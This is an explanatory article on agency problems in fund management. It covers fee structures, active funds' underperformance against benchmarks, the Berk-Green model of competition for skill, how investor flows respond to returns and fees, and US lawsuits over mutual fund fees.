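# Agency costs and empirical failures in delegated asset management

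## How money is managed for others and what an agency cost is

Asset management is the business of investing other people's money. Households, pension plans, insurers, charities and governments hand their savings to professional managers, who choose which shares, bonds and other assets to buy and charge a fee. In the late 1700s, a Dutch merchant and broker invited subscriptions to a pooled trust so that people with limited means could spread their risk, according to *How US-Registered Investment Companies Operate and the Core Principles Underlying Their Regulation* (2025), by the Investment Company Institute (ICI), the trade association of US funds. The first mutual fund opened in Boston in March 1924.

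Delegation lets a saver with a few thousand dollars own a small part of several hundred companies without studying any of them. But the manager who chooses the investments also has an interest in fees, bonuses and a career, which can conflict with the saver's interests. The saver sees little of the manager's work and has to judge it by returns, which depend far more on the market and luck than on the manager's decisions. Economists call this conflict of interest an agency problem, and the resulting cost to the saver an agency cost.

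### From the saver to the stock market

A hypothetical nurse in the United States has $125,000 in mutual funds, all in a workplace retirement plan. This is the median holding among US households that own mutual funds, according to ICI's *2026 Investment Company Fact Book* (2026). The employer chooses which funds the plan offers, and the nurse picks one that buys US shares.

The nurse now owns part of a mutual fund, a company or trust that pools the money of many investors. The fund typically has no employees. Its board of directors contracts with a management company, which US law calls the fund's investment adviser. The management company assigns a portfolio manager to choose the investments, and the portfolio manager sends orders to brokers, who carry them out. Savers outside a workplace plan often buy into the same fund through a financial adviser or a broker, who needs a sales agreement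 with the fund before offering its shares.

Investors elect the board to represent them, and a majority of investors must approve any increase in the management fee. However, according to ICI, the management company usually founds the fund, supplies its officers and recruits the independent directors who will oversee the company's work.

| Party | What it does | Who pays it, and on what basis |
|---|---|---|
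| Employer | Chooses the menu of funds | Nobody; the plan is part of the employee's pay package |
| Financial adviser or broker | Recommends funds or runs an account | The saver, through a yearly percentage of assets, a fixed or hourly fee, or a commission on sales |
| Management company | Runs the fund | The fund, through a yearly percentage of its assets |
| Portfolio manager | Chooses the investments | The management company, through salary and bonus |
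| Broker who executes trades | Buys and sells for the fund | The fund, through a charge on each trade |
| Custodian, transfer agent, auditor | Keep the securities, keep the register of owners, certify the accounts | The fund, through service fees |

Most of these payments come out of the fund's assets, so the nurse never receives a bill. The expense ratio is the fund's yearly charges as a share of its assets, excluding trading costs. ICI reports that the asset-weighted average expense ratio for US equity mutual funds fell from 0.99% in 2000 to 0.40% in 2025. For exchange-traded funds that follow a share index, it was 0.14%. On $125,000, the two current rates come to $500 and $175 a year. If the investments earn 6% a year before charges, the difference compounds to about $49,000 over thirty years. Weighted averages understate what the typical fund charges because savers put more money into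 the cheaper ones. The simple average for those same exchange-traded funds was 0.45%.

Advisers, too, usually charge a percentage of assets, though many add other fees. The Investment Adviser Association, their US trade body, argues in InvestmentNews' *Asset-based fees remain dominant, fixed and hourly models gaining ground among RIAs* that this ties advisers' pay to their clients' success. The argument is only half right, because new deposits raise the fee as much as investment gains do. If a manager who charges 0.40% a year earns clients an extra $10 million, the yearly fee rises by $40,000. If the manager's sales staff bring in $10 million of new deposits, the fee rises by the same amount, but the existing clients gain nothing. The fee also rises when the whole market does. Rising markets supplied more than 80% of the industry's gross revenue growth in 2025, according to *An Imperative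 for Growth*, the Boston Consulting Group's yearly industry survey (Fages, Burkhardt and colleagues, 2026).

### The size of the industry and its main products

Fages and colleagues estimate that professionals managed $147 trillion worldwide in 2025 and earned $463 billion in revenue from it, or roughly 0.3% of assets. The Investment Adviser Association's *2026 Investment Adviser Industry Snapshot Shows Continued Growth in Demand* (2026) reports $176.8 trillion for the 16,544 advisers on the US federal register alone. Advisers' regulatory filings report assets before subtracting borrowed money, and two firms can both count the same dollar when one invests through the other, so the larger total is probably less useful for judging how much people have entrusted to managers.

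Mutual funds and similar funds are the largest regulated part of delegated asset management. A mutual fund buys back its shares on request at the next calculated net asset value (NAV), which is the market value of its holdings minus its debts, divided by the number of shares. An exchange-traded fund (ETF) is similar, but investors trade its shares with each other on a stock exchange. Either can be active, with a manager who picks investments, or passive, with a portfolio that copies an index. ICI estimates that regulated open-end funds held $88.0 trillion worldwide at the end of 2025, including $31.4 trillion in US mutual funds and $13.4 trillion in US ETFs.

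Hedge funds are private investment pools for institutions and wealthy individuals. Their managers may borrow heavily, bet on falling prices and restrict withdrawals, and they usually take a share of the profits on top of a yearly fee. HFR's *Hedge Fund Launches Highest in Four Years as Investors Position for Volatility* estimates hedge fund capital at $5.16 trillion at the start of 2026.

Private equity funds collect commitments from investors for around ten years, buy whole companies and try to sell them at a profit. Because the companies have no daily market price, the fund's value before they are sold is based on the manager's own estimates. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, collects confidential reports on private funds from advisers that run at least $150 million in them. According to the SEC's *Annual Staff Report Relating to the Use of Form PF Data*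 (2026), those advisers ran 25,012 private equity funds and 9,917 hedge funds in the second quarter of 2025, and private funds of all kinds had more than $16 trillion in net assets. Pension plans and non-profit organisations are among the investors, so a teacher or nurse may have money in private equity without having chosen it.

In a discretionary account, the client owns the securities directly rather than through a pooled fund. The manager trades them without asking first, within a mandate that states the account's purpose and limits. InvestmentNews reports that more than 94% of US advisers had such authority over client portfolios in 2024. Managed accounts in the United States held $16.3 trillion at the end of 2025, according to MMI (2026), an industry trade association.

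In the figures of Fages and colleagues, passive products make up 25% of managed assets but only 5% of managers' revenue, or about 0.06% of those assets a year. Alternatives, which include hedge funds, private equity, real estate and private loans, make up 18% of assets and about half of revenue. That is about 0.85% of those assets a year, before counting the profit shares of hedge funds and private equity. On average, then, managers earn the most per dollar from the products whose results clients find hardest to check. A failure of delegation could be expensive in these products, although the higher fees do not show that clients overpay, since running a private equity fund costs more than copying an index.

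### What counts as an agency cost

The standard definition comes from Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*. An agency relationship, in their terms, is a contract in which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and hands over some authority to make decisions. If both of them look after their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. Agency cost is the sum of what follows from that:

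- monitoring, which is what the principal spends to watch and limit the agent, through audits and reports but also through budget limits, pay schemes and operating rules;
- bonding, which is what the agent spends to guarantee good conduct, or to make sure of compensating the principal if the guarantee fails;
- residual loss, which is the money value of whatever divergence remains between the agent's decisions and those that would have served the principal best.

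In a hypothetical case, an endowment gives a manager $100 million to invest and pays a consultant $60,000 a year to check on the manager. The manager spends $40,000 on an outside audit to reassure the endowment. The manager's portfolio still leaves the endowment $300,000 a year worse off than one chosen solely in the endowment's interest. The agency cost is the sum of these amounts, $400,000, or 0.4% of assets. The endowment should not spend another $100,000 on checking if that would cut the residual loss by only $50,000. Some loss therefore remains in any sensible arrangement, which is why Jensen and Meckling call an agent's failure to maximise value "perfectly consistent with efficiency".

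The manager's fee is not itself an agency cost, because a client who pays a fair price for honest work is buying a service. Residual loss is hard to measure because it requires comparison with a portfolio that nobody held. Jensen and Meckling wrote about company managers and shareholders and left other cases to other researchers, but they stressed that the agency problem exists in all cooperative efforts. In fund management, it can arise at every link in the nurse's chain.

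The law imposes a fiduciary duty on investment advisers to narrow the gap. Under the SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019), this includes a duty of care, to give advice in the client's best interest in light of the client's objectives, and a duty of loyalty, not to place the adviser's interest ahead of the client's. The adviser must either eliminate a conflict of interest or disclose it fully and fairly enough for the client to give informed consent, so much of the conduct that an economist would count as an agency cost is lawful. Brokers who recommend investments to households come under a separate standard. Clients have difficulty telling which standard applies, since most financial professionals are now registered as both brokers and advisers, according to FINRA (2026), the brokers' self-regulatory body.

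### Why results say so little about the manager

Clients of a fund manager have to judge the manager by returns. They cannot observe effort, because a month of careful research and a month of copying the index produce much the same kind of statement. They also cannot observe skill at the time of hiring, and managers who lack it have every reason to present themselves as skilled.

A client needs a benchmark to judge a manager's return. The benchmark is a market index of similar investments, such as an index of large US companies for a fund that buys their shares. Alpha is the fund's return minus the return expected for the same risk, as estimated from the benchmark or a more elaborate risk model. Gross alpha is measured before fees and net alpha after them. Tracking error is the standard deviation of the yearly difference between the fund's return and the benchmark's.

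Now suppose a manager is truly skilled, with an alpha of 1% a year and a tracking error of 5%. In a single year the gap between fund and benchmark will typically land anywhere from 4 points below to 6 points above. Averaging over more years shrinks the noise, but only with the square root of their number. The usual test divides the average by its margin of error, which gives the t-statistic:

t = alpha × √years / tracking error

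Researchers usually require a t of about 2, which a manager with no skill would reach by luck about once in forty tries. With the numbers above, 1 × √years / 5 = 2, so √years = 10 and the client needs 100 years of data. Because 2 is only the expected t after a century, the measured t would still fall below 2 about half the time. For an 80% chance of passing the test, the client would need some 200 years. If the manager charges 0.40%, net alpha is 0.60%, and the client needs nearly 280 years for the expected t on net returns to reach 2.

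Over the ten years that a patient client might allow, this skilled manager has roughly a one-in-four chance of trailing the benchmark before fees. Of 1,000 managers with no skill and the same tracking error, about 260 would beat it by more than 1% a year. Both figures assume that yearly gaps are independent and follow a bell curve. A client who fires the losers and hires the winners will often be wrong. Measuring returns monthly or daily does not help, because the precision of an average return depends on the length of the record.

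Some quantities are easier to measure than average return. Estimates of volatility, unlike those of average return, improve with more frequent data, and five years of monthly returns are enough to estimate a tracking error of 5% to within about half a percentage point. Fees are known in advance, and clients can observe holdings and trades directly where a fund discloses them. Researchers can also pool thousands of funds, which no single client can do, so that much of the luck of individual managers averages out.

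### How researchers look for an agency problem

An honest manager can perform poorly through bad luck or lack of skill, so poor results alone are not proof of disloyalty. Researchers therefore ask what an agent would do differently if pay, ranking or job security guided the choice, and then compare agents who face that incentive with agents who do not.

Comparing two groups of brokers who advise similar customers can test whether pay shapes their advice. One group earns a commission on a costly fund and nothing on a cheap one that holds the same shares, while the other earns a flat salary. If pay shapes the advice, the first group should recommend the costly fund more often, but if brokers merely misjudge funds, the error should be about as common in both groups. A stronger test compares commissions of different sizes, because if pay matters, a 5% commission should sway more recommendations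 than a 1% commission.

Such a comparison can mislead because agents are not assigned to incentives at random. Brokers who like to sell may seek out commission jobs, and customers who want costly funds may seek out those brokers. To address this, researchers can follow the same agent before and after a change in the rules, or look at one manager who runs two accounts on different terms. Timing can also help. If a manager's bonus depends on the fund's value on 31 December, odd behaviour that appears in the last days of December and vanishes in January is hard to attribute to temperament.

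Even a clean result of this kind shows only that the incentive changed what the agent did. To call the change an agency cost, researchers also have to show that it left the client worse off, through a higher fee, a lower return or unwanted risk. They also have to ask whether the client knowingly accepted that harm in exchange for something else.

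## Why active funds trail their benchmarks after fees

Most actively managed funds earn their investors less than the index they try to beat. Michael Jensen documented this in 1968 for 115 US mutual funds. In 1997, as Tonks recounts, Mark Carhart found that past winners did not keep winning once he allowed for the market's return and for funds' leanings towards small companies, cheap companies and shares that had recently risen. Eugene Fama and Kenneth French found in 2010 that the average fund roughly matched the market before fees and trailed it afterwards, according to Pedersen's *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management* (2018).

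Economists explain this record in two ways. Some argue that savers are paying for skill that most managers lack, which makes the fee close to a pure loss. Others argue that many managers are skilled, but that investors keep adding money to the good funds until their advantage is gone. Clients would see much the same returns in either case, but only the first explanation involves an agency problem.

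### The record up to 2026

The most quoted figures come from SPIVA ("S&P Indices Versus Active"), a scorecard that S&P Dow Jones Indices has published since 2002. The company licenses its indices to passive funds, so it has a stake in the results. *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026) reports that 79% of active funds that buy large US companies trailed the S&P 500 in 2025, and 67% did in the first half of 2026. In the same half-year, only 38% of emerging-market funds trailed their index.

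Results over six months are mostly noise, and active funds' long-term record is worse. Swedroe's *Active Management's Persistent Failure* reports that 95.0% of US equity funds trailed their benchmarks over the twenty years to 2025, and fewer than half survived. The average fund fell short by 2.59% a year, but the average dollar fell short by 1.47% because investors keep more of their money in the better funds. In Europe, 94% of equity funds trailed over the ten years to mid-2026, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA Europe Mid-Year 2026* (2026).

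Ganti, Di Gioia and Flaherty's *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard* compares returns before and after fees over the ten years to 2025 to show how much of active funds' underperformance is due to fees. The comparison includes institutional accounts, which are portfolios that managers run for pension funds and other large clients.

| Type of portfolio | Trailed before fees | Trailed after fees |
|---|---|---|
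| Equity mutual funds | 71% | 87% |
| Equity institutional accounts | 72% | 80% |
| Bond mutual funds | 38% | 73% |
| Bond institutional accounts | 42% | 50% |

Most bond funds beat their index before fees but not after, while most equity funds trail theirs even before fees. These before-fee returns are still net of other costs, because Ganti and colleagues add back only the fund's expense ratio. *Mutual Fund Performance*, an older study of US funds, found that the shares funds held beat the market by 1.3% a year, yet the funds' net returns trailed it by 1%. Expenses and trading costs accounted for 1.6 points of that 2.3-point difference, and cash and other holdings besides shares accounted for the other 0.7.

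*Active U.S. Funds Not Quite So Bad?* (LeCompte, 2026) summarises a draft in which Martijn Cremers, Jon Fulkerson and Timothy Riley argue that SPIVA makes active funds look worse than they are. They object that S&P counts a closed fund as a failure whatever it returned, gives tiny funds the same weight as giant ones, and compares funds with indices that nobody can buy without paying fees. Morningstar's *US Active/Passive Barometer Report* (2026) meets the last objection by comparing active funds with index funds' returns after fees. By that measure, 25% of active funds survived and beat their index counterparts over the ten years to June 2026. The figure was 13% for funds investing in large US companies and 45% for bond funds.

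Weighting funds by assets narrows the gap further. In Morningstar's data, the average active dollar in broad large-company funds earned 1.3 percentage points a year less than the average passive dollar over the decade. The gap was 2.0 points in funds that hold fast-growing large companies, and there was none in funds that hold cheaply priced ones. The critics are probably right that SPIVA's percentages exaggerate the loss on a typical dollar, but active dollars still trail passive ones in most of the fund categories where Americans hold shares.

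### Sharpe's arithmetic and Pedersen's objection

Sharpe (1991), in *The Arithmetic of Active Management*, argued that simple arithmetic explains why active investors on average trail passive ones after costs. He called an investor passive if she holds every security in the market in proportion to its value, and active otherwise. If the whole market is worth $100 billion and returns 10% in a year, it gains $10 billion. Passive investors who own $30 billion of it gain $3 billion. The other $7 billion goes to active investors, who own the remaining $70 billion and so also earn 10%. The average active dollar therefore earns the market return before costs. After costs it earns less than the average passive dollar, because active investors spend more on research and trading.

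The argument holds even if the market prices shares badly, because one active investor's gain is another's loss. It implies less about mutual funds than people often suppose, because Sharpe's active investors also include households, hedge funds and everyone else who does not hold the market. Mutual funds as a group could beat the market if those other investors lost enough to them, and only data such as those above can show whether they do.

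Pedersen disputes a different assumption, which Sharpe put in a footnote, that passive investors buy before the period begins and do not sell until it ends. They have to keep trading because companies issue new shares, buy back old ones and move in and out of indices. Someone who bought the same percentage of every listed US company in 1926 and then never traded would, ten years later, have owned a share of the market only about 60% as large. When such changes force passive investors to buy, active investors can sell to them at a premium.

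Pedersen estimates that passive investors lose roughly 0.18% a year by missing the initial sale of new listings and buying afterwards. New listings come to about 1.2% of the US market a year, and their price typically jumps by 10% to 20% when trading starts, so the loss is roughly 1.2% × 15%. Index changes cost more. Pedersen cites Antti Petajisto, who found that shares joining the S&P 500 rose by 8.8% on average between the announcement and the day index funds had to own them, and estimated that index changes cost index investors at least 0.21% to 0.28% a year.

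These sums are enough to break Sharpe's equality, so active management does not have to lose in aggregate, but they are too small to make up for active funds' poor record. If passive investors own a quarter of the market and lose 0.25% a year to active ones, the active investors gain only about 0.08% a year on their holdings. The S&P 500's return also already reflects the cost of index changes, so funds that trail the index do so even after that cost has lowered its return. Pedersen, a principal at the investment firm AQR, accepts that the value active managers add may well be below their typical fees.

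### The case that fees buy nothing

A client would need roughly two centuries of returns to tell a manager with an alpha of 1% a year from one who was merely lucky, so a management company can charge for active management whether or not its managers have skill. On this reading, the client's net alpha is negative, and equal in size to the fee plus whatever the fund wastes on trading, so we would expect roughly the result that Fama and French found.

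But poor returns alone do not prove disloyalty, and anyone who holds this view must also explain how savers behave. For decades, savers have kept moving money towards funds that have recently done well, despite Carhart's finding that good returns do not last. Either they keep making the same mistake or something else stops the returns from lasting.

### How competition could remove the gains

Berk and Green (2004), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, propose that the money savers put into active funds holds back the funds' returns. Their model assumes that a manager's skill adds less per dollar as a fund grows. A manager with a few hundred million dollars can buy the most promising investments without moving their prices. With several billion, the manager has to trade in larger blocks at worse prices, or spread the same research across more companies.

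In the simplest version, let s be the manager's skill, the yearly return over the benchmark on the first dollar. Let f be the fee and q the size of the fund. Costs per dollar rise in proportion to size, as a·q. An investor's expected alpha is then

s − f − a·q

Investors add money as long as this is positive and withdraw it when it is negative. They stop when it reaches zero, which gives the size of the fund:

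q = (s − f) / a

Take a manager with a skill of 4% who charges 1%, and let costs rise by 1% for every billion dollars.

| Fund size | Skill | Costs | Fee | Investors' alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 4% | 1% | 1% | +2% |
| $2 billion | 4% | 2% | 1% | +1% |
| $3 billion | 4% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| $4 billion | 4% | 4% | 1% | −1% |

The fund settles at $3 billion. The manager's ideas earn $120 million a year over the benchmark, costs take $90 million and the fee takes the remaining $30 million. Investors earn what they would have earned in the index. A less able manager with a skill of 2% ends up managing $1 billion and collecting $10 million in fees, and those investors also earn zero alpha. Both funds have a gross alpha of 1%, equal to the fee. The difference in skill shows only in the size of the funds, which is why Berk and Green hold that we cannot judge from average returns whether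 managers are skilled.

Three billion dollars is more than this manager can use well. Gains after costs, s·q − a·q², peak at $40 million when the manager actively invests $2 billion. The manager can collect all of that by charging 2% on $2 billion, or by charging 1%, letting the fund grow to $4 billion and putting half of it in the index. Nobody loses by this in the model because investors can see what the manager is doing, but the same can't be assumed of closet indexing in real funds.

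The model also explains why funds that beat their benchmarks do not keep doing so. Neither investors nor managers know s, so both estimate it from past returns. With Berk and Green's values, a fund that beats its benchmark by 10 points in its first year raises investors' estimate of its skill by about 0.8 points. The same success in the tenth year raises it by only about 0.5, because investors also weigh the fund's earlier returns. In the example above, the first-year success would draw in about $0.8 billion, which would bring expected alpha back to zero. Investors in the model are therefore sensible to chase returns, although their deposits stop those returns from continuing.

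Berk and Green then asked how much skill managers would need for the model to resemble the US fund industry. They matched the model by eye to fund survival rates between 1969 and 1999 and to the way money follows performance. The match required new managers to have an average skill of 6.5%, with a standard deviation of 6 points. They set the fee at 1.5%, 0.83 standard deviations below that average, so about 80% of managers have enough skill to earn back their fees.

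The figure refers to the first dollar a manager invests, before the fund's size reduces returns, and even the best of these managers earn their clients no excess return. It also depends on the assumption that investors respond correctly to evidence. If many investors are inattentive and leave their savings in poor funds for years, those funds would survive longer, and the inattention would appear in the calibration as skill.

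Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, argues that the model also contains errors. A fund grows when its investments rise in value, even without new deposits, and according to Farnsworth, Berk and Green account incorrectly for the resulting departures from the fund's optimal size. In Farnsworth's alternative, investors judge a manager against rival managers as well as the benchmark. If the criticism is right, it probably weakens the 80% figure, which depends on fitting the model to fund flows, more than it weakens the general point that competition among investors can use up a manager's gains.

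### Skill measured in dollars

If a fund's size reflects its manager's skill, percentage return is the wrong way to measure that skill. In *Measuring skill in the mutual fund industry*, Berk and van Binsbergen (2015) instead measure value added, which is a fund's gross alpha multiplied by its assets. A fund with a gross alpha of 1% on $3 billion adds $30 million a year. They find that the average fund adds about $3.2 million a year, that differences between funds last for up to ten years, and that funds that collect more in fees today tend to perform better later. These findings are hard to explain if all success is luck.

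From 1977 to 2011, the mean fund added $270,000 in value a month but the median fund lost $20,000, according to the research digest CXO Advisory. More than half of the funds therefore destroyed value, and a minority of successful ones raised the mean. Pedersen notes that results also depend on the sample and the benchmark. Berk and van Binsbergen find that funds beat the market before fees and match it afterwards, whereas Fama and French find that they match it before fees and trail it afterwards. CXO Advisory points out that foreign shares matter to the funds' success in Berk and van Binsbergen's data, which makes choosing a benchmark even harder.

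Value added also does not measure whether clients benefit. A $20 billion fund with a gross alpha of 0.05% and a fee of 0.8% adds $10 million a year, three times the average, but charges $160 million. Its investors end up $150 million a year worse off than the benchmark. Positive value added shows that managers extract money from markets, but it does not show whether they deserve their fees.

### Where the competitive account runs into trouble

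Berk and Green predict a net alpha of zero. A slightly negative alpha would still be broadly consistent with their model, because real index funds also charge fees, about 0.14% a year for the average dollar in share-index ETFs. Swedroe's figure for the average active dollar is a shortfall of 1.47% a year, about ten times that fee. This shortfall is measured against an index without adjusting for risk, but SPIVA's risk-adjusted comparison is even less favorable to active funds, with 97.7% trailing over the twenty years. It is difficult to believe that rational investors kept expecting more than they got for two decades without adjusting.

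The relation between fees and performance is a more serious problem for the model. In the model, a fund that charges one percentage point more must also earn one point more before fees, or investors will withdraw money until it does. In 2009, Javier Gil-Bazo and Pablo Ruiz-Verdú found the opposite among US equity funds, where those with worse returns before fees charged higher fees. They suggest that investors who watch performance leave bad funds, and that those who stay respond so little to performance that the fund can charge them more.

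Recent figures support the same conclusion, but less decisively because they are all after fees. Morningstar sorted funds by their fees at the start of the decade to June 2026. Over that decade, 33% of the cheapest fifth survived and beat their passive rivals, compared with 20% of the most expensive fifth. Among funds investing in large US companies, the rates were 22% and 9%. Fees account for part of that gap, but competition for good managers should have removed all of it. Morningstar's later summary, *Active fund manager success rates ticked up* (2026), found that cheap funds had better odds in 16 of 20 categories.

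The average dollar in active funds beat the average fund in 16 of Morningstar's 20 categories, so investors do put more money in better and cheaper funds. This partly supports Berk and Green's model, but in the model money moves freely enough to make the two averages equal.

Pedersen summarises his work with Nicolae Gârleanu, which argues that finding a good manager takes work, as finding an underpriced share does, and that only investors who pay for the search can expect to come out ahead. A pension fund with $1 billion to invest gains $5 million a year from a manager who adds 0.5%, so it can easily afford a team to look for one, while a saver with $125,000 would gain only $625. Households would therefore tend to end up with the poor funds and institutions with the good ones. Pedersen cites research by Joseph Gerakos, Juhani Linnainmaa and Adair Morse in which institutional managers beat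 their benchmarks by 0.42% a year after fees.

In the SPIVA figures, 72% of institutional accounts trailed their benchmarks before fees, compared with 71% of mutual funds. Institutional accounts did better than mutual funds after fees, largely because big clients negotiate lower fees. This advantage seems to reflect bargaining power more than skill at choosing managers. The comparison is rough because it counts accounts instead of dollars and relies on returns that managers report voluntarily.

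On balance, the evidence suggests that a minority of managers have real skill and keep most of what it earns, while many other funds charge for skill that their investors never receive. Luck is common in both groups. Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues report in *Persistence Scorecard* that only 4.5% of large-company funds in the top half of the rankings stayed there over five years, fewer than the roughly 6% expected by chance.

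### Evidence that could settle it

The competitive account depends entirely on costs that rise with fund size. Researchers can test for these costs when money arrives for reasons unrelated to skill, such as when a ratings firm changes its formula and some funds gain a star with the same manager and the same shares. If Berk and Green are right, the new deposits should lower those funds' later returns, most of all in funds that invest in small companies, where large orders move prices. If returns hold steady as the funds grow, something other than size must be keeping alpha from investors.

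Another test is how investors respond when fees rise. If the manager in the worked example raises the fee from 1% to 1.5% with no change in skill, investors who pay attention to fees should withdraw money until the fund has shrunk from $3 billion to $2.5 billion and their alpha is zero again. If the manager is exploiting investors who do not look at fees, most of the money will stay, and those investors will lose an extra 0.5% a year.

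## What keeps fees in check: investor withdrawals and lawsuits

Savers who think a fund charges too much can withdraw their money, and in the United States they can also sue. Sirri and Tufano (1998), in *Costly Search and Mutual Fund Flows*, studied 690 US equity funds between 1971 and 1990 and found no measurable change in flows when funds raised their fees. Funds that cut their fees did attract money, and a cut of 0.2 percentage points was associated with about 4 points of extra growth. If savers had watched fees closely, funds that raised them would have lost assets to cheaper rivals, and withdrawals would have been enough to keep fees in check.

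The result may have an innocent explanation, which is that a fund raises its fee to pay for advertising, and the new customers this attracts hide the departure of old ones. To judge how much withdrawals restrain fees, we need to know what savers respond to.

### How money follows returns

Fund flows are the part of a fund's growth that comes from investors. If a fund starts the year with $100 million, earns 10% and ends with $120 million, its flow is 10%, because investors added $10 million. Sirri and Tufano ranked each fund's return among funds with the same objective, then compared the ranks with the next year's flows.

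Savers moved money into the best-performing funds far more readily than they withdrew it from the worst. Within the top fifth of funds, a rise of five percentiles in the performance ranking, say from the 85th to the 90th, was associated with an extra flow of 8.4% of assets. Elsewhere in the ranking, the same rise was associated with at most 1.4%, and within the bottom fifth it made practically no difference. The worst funds tend to close and disappear from databases, which might have distorted these results. But for 1987 to 1990 the researchers also had records of 58 funds that had closed, and the pattern held when they counted each closure as a complete withdrawal.

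Economists call this relation convex because it curves upwards on a graph. Management companies earn a percentage of assets, so convexity means they gain more from a very good year than they lose from a very bad one. This may tempt them to take more risk.

Spiegel and Zhang (2013), in *Mutual fund risk and market share-adjusted fund flows*, argue that the curve is a statistical illusion. Researchers usually pool all funds and measure flow as a percentage of each fund's assets, although flows respond differently to performance in different kinds of fund. Suppose established funds always finish close to the benchmark and have no net flow when they match it. Young funds either beat or trail it by 10 points, and they grow by 10% a year plus 1% for every point of excess return. The pooled data then show zero flow for funds that trail by 10 points, zero for those that match the benchmark and 20%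 for those that beat it by 10. Investors seem not to penalize poor performance, yet each young fund that trails grows 10 points less than it would have if it had matched the benchmark. When Spiegel and Zhang allowed for such differences between funds, most of the curve disappeared, and when they measured flows by changes in market share, they found a straight line.

The pattern may also have changed over time. *Changes in Mutual Fund Flows and Managerial Incentives* (2010) reports that flows became less sensitive to high returns after 2000. Broman and Lovelace, in *A U‐Shaped Flow–Performance Sensitivity Across the Globe*, find that savers worldwide now respond most strongly at the top and bottom of the performance ranking, especially in the latest decade, although the older convex pattern still appears in rankings based on three years of returns. They suggest that investors hurry to leave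 a falling fund because those who stay bear the cost of selling assets to pay those who leave. However, Cheng, Kong and colleagues (2025) find in a large broker's account records that savers are slower to leave losing funds with lottery-like features.

The claim that investors withdraw almost nothing from poorly performing funds therefore probably describes the 1970s and 1980s better than the present. The dispute matters less for fees than it might seem, because both sides agree that money follows returns, and returns are weak evidence of whether a fee is worth paying. Suppose two funds have equally skilled managers, tracking errors of 5% and independent luck, but one charges a percentage point more. The more expensive fund will still have the better three-year record about 40% of the time.

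Roussanov, Ruan and Wei (2020), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in (Imperfectly) Rational Markets?*, tested whether savers learn from returns as sensibly as Berk and Green assumed. They estimated from funds' returns that managers' average skill was 1.4% a year, and from the money moving in and out of funds that savers believed it was 6.3%. The second estimate is close to the 6.5% that Berk and Green needed to fit their model to the fund industry. The two models define skill a little differently, but the similarity suggests that Berk and Green's figure reflects savers' optimism more than managers' ability.

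Savers also gave too much weight to recent results. According to Roussanov and colleagues, a rational investor would give a return from five years ago about 26% less weight than last year's, whereas savers gave it 90% less. They were slow to act on their beliefs too, so a typical fund took six years to get halfway to its efficient size. At that pace, if a manager raised a fund's fee and savers ought to withdraw $500 million in response, $250 million of it would still be in the fund six years later.

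Savers are at least partly rational. Van Binsbergen, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Capital Allocation and the Market for Mutual Funds*, find that savers respond less to good returns in funds where growth erodes performance faster, as the competitive account predicts. Roussanov and colleagues estimate that institutional investors came closer to rational learning than households did, although both groups were optimistic and slow to learn.

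### Why savers overlook fees

Overlooking a fee is expensive. If the nurse's $125,000 earns 6% a year before charges, it will grow to about $641,000 over thirty years in a fund that charges 0.4%, but only to about $482,000 in one that charges 1.4%. The $159,000 difference is about a quarter of the larger sum and more than the nurse had at the start. In the first year, however, the extra fee is only about $1,250, deducted in small daily amounts.

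Brad Barber, Terrance Odean and Lu Zheng showed in 2005 that savers react to the charges they can see. They compared front-end loads, which are sales commissions that a fund deducts when a saver buys, with the yearly operating expenses it takes from its assets. Between 1970 and 1999, US equity funds with higher loads attracted less money, but those with higher operating expenses did not. A saver who puts $10,000 into a fund with a 5% load sees $500 deducted on the first day. Operating expenses of 1% a year cost more than that over seven years, but the saver sees only a slightly lower return.

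Barber and colleagues attributed investors' weak response to expenses partly to marketing. Part of a fund's yearly expenses pays for advertising and distribution, which bring in new savers to replace any who leave because of the cost. Roussanov, Ruan and Wei note that marketing has historically absorbed about a third of the US fund industry's fee revenue. This spending does nothing for the returns of the savers who pay for it.

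High fees could still be fair if they paid for something savers value, such as advice or good service. James Choi, David Laibson and Brigitte Madrian ruled this out in an experiment published in 2010. They asked participants, including Wharton MBA students and Harvard undergraduates, to divide $10,000 among four S&P 500 index funds, and paid them according to how their portfolios performed. Because the experimenters made the payments, the fund companies' service was irrelevant and the only sensible choice was the cheapest fund.

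More than 95% of the students who received only the funds' prospectuses failed to minimise fees. With a one-page summary of the fees added, students chose cheaper funds, but more than 80% still did not minimise fees. Another group received a summary of each fund's average return since it opened. These averages differed mainly because the funds had opened in different years, yet the students moved towards funds with higher averages, which also charged more. Most savers know less about finance than Wharton students do, although people investing their life savings might take more care than participants in an experiment.

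Outside the laboratory, many savers rely on ratings. Morningstar gives each fund one to five stars by comparing its past risk-adjusted returns with those of similar funds. Itzhak Ben-David, Jiacui Li, Andrea Rossi and Yang Song found in 2022 that star ratings and recent returns explain where fund investors put their money better than any standard model of risk. Fees affect the ratings because Morningstar uses returns after expenses, but savers who follow the ratings respond to fees only through their effect on past returns, which are mostly the result of luck.

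Over longer periods, savers as a group have moved to cheaper funds. Much of the fall in the average expense ratio since 2000 came from their move to index funds, which they choose mainly for the low cost. Price competition therefore works for savers who look for a low price, and the legal dispute over fees has largely been about whether those savers also protect others from high fees.

### Suing the management company

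Congress amended the Investment Company Act in 1970 because it doubted that fund boards bargained hard over fees. The new section 36(b) gave management companies a fiduciary duty regarding the payments they receive from a fund and let any investor in the fund sue them for breaching that duty. The investor has to prove the breach to a judge, without a jury, and cannot recover fees paid more than a year before the suit.

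Any money recovered in a lawsuit over fees goes to the fund. If a saver with $10,000 in a $10 billion fund wins back $50 million, the saver's share is $50. Lawyers who work for part of the award therefore have much more reason to bring these cases than savers do.

The usual test comes from *Gartenberg v. Merrill Lynch Asset Management*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1982. A fee is unlawful if it is so large that it bears no reasonable relationship to the services and could not have resulted from arm's-length bargaining, meaning bargaining between independent parties. Judges consider:

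- the nature and quality of the services;
- how much profit the fund brings the management company;
- any side benefits the company gains from running the fund;
- whether savers share in the savings as the fund grows;
- what comparable funds pay;
- how independent, informed and careful the directors were.

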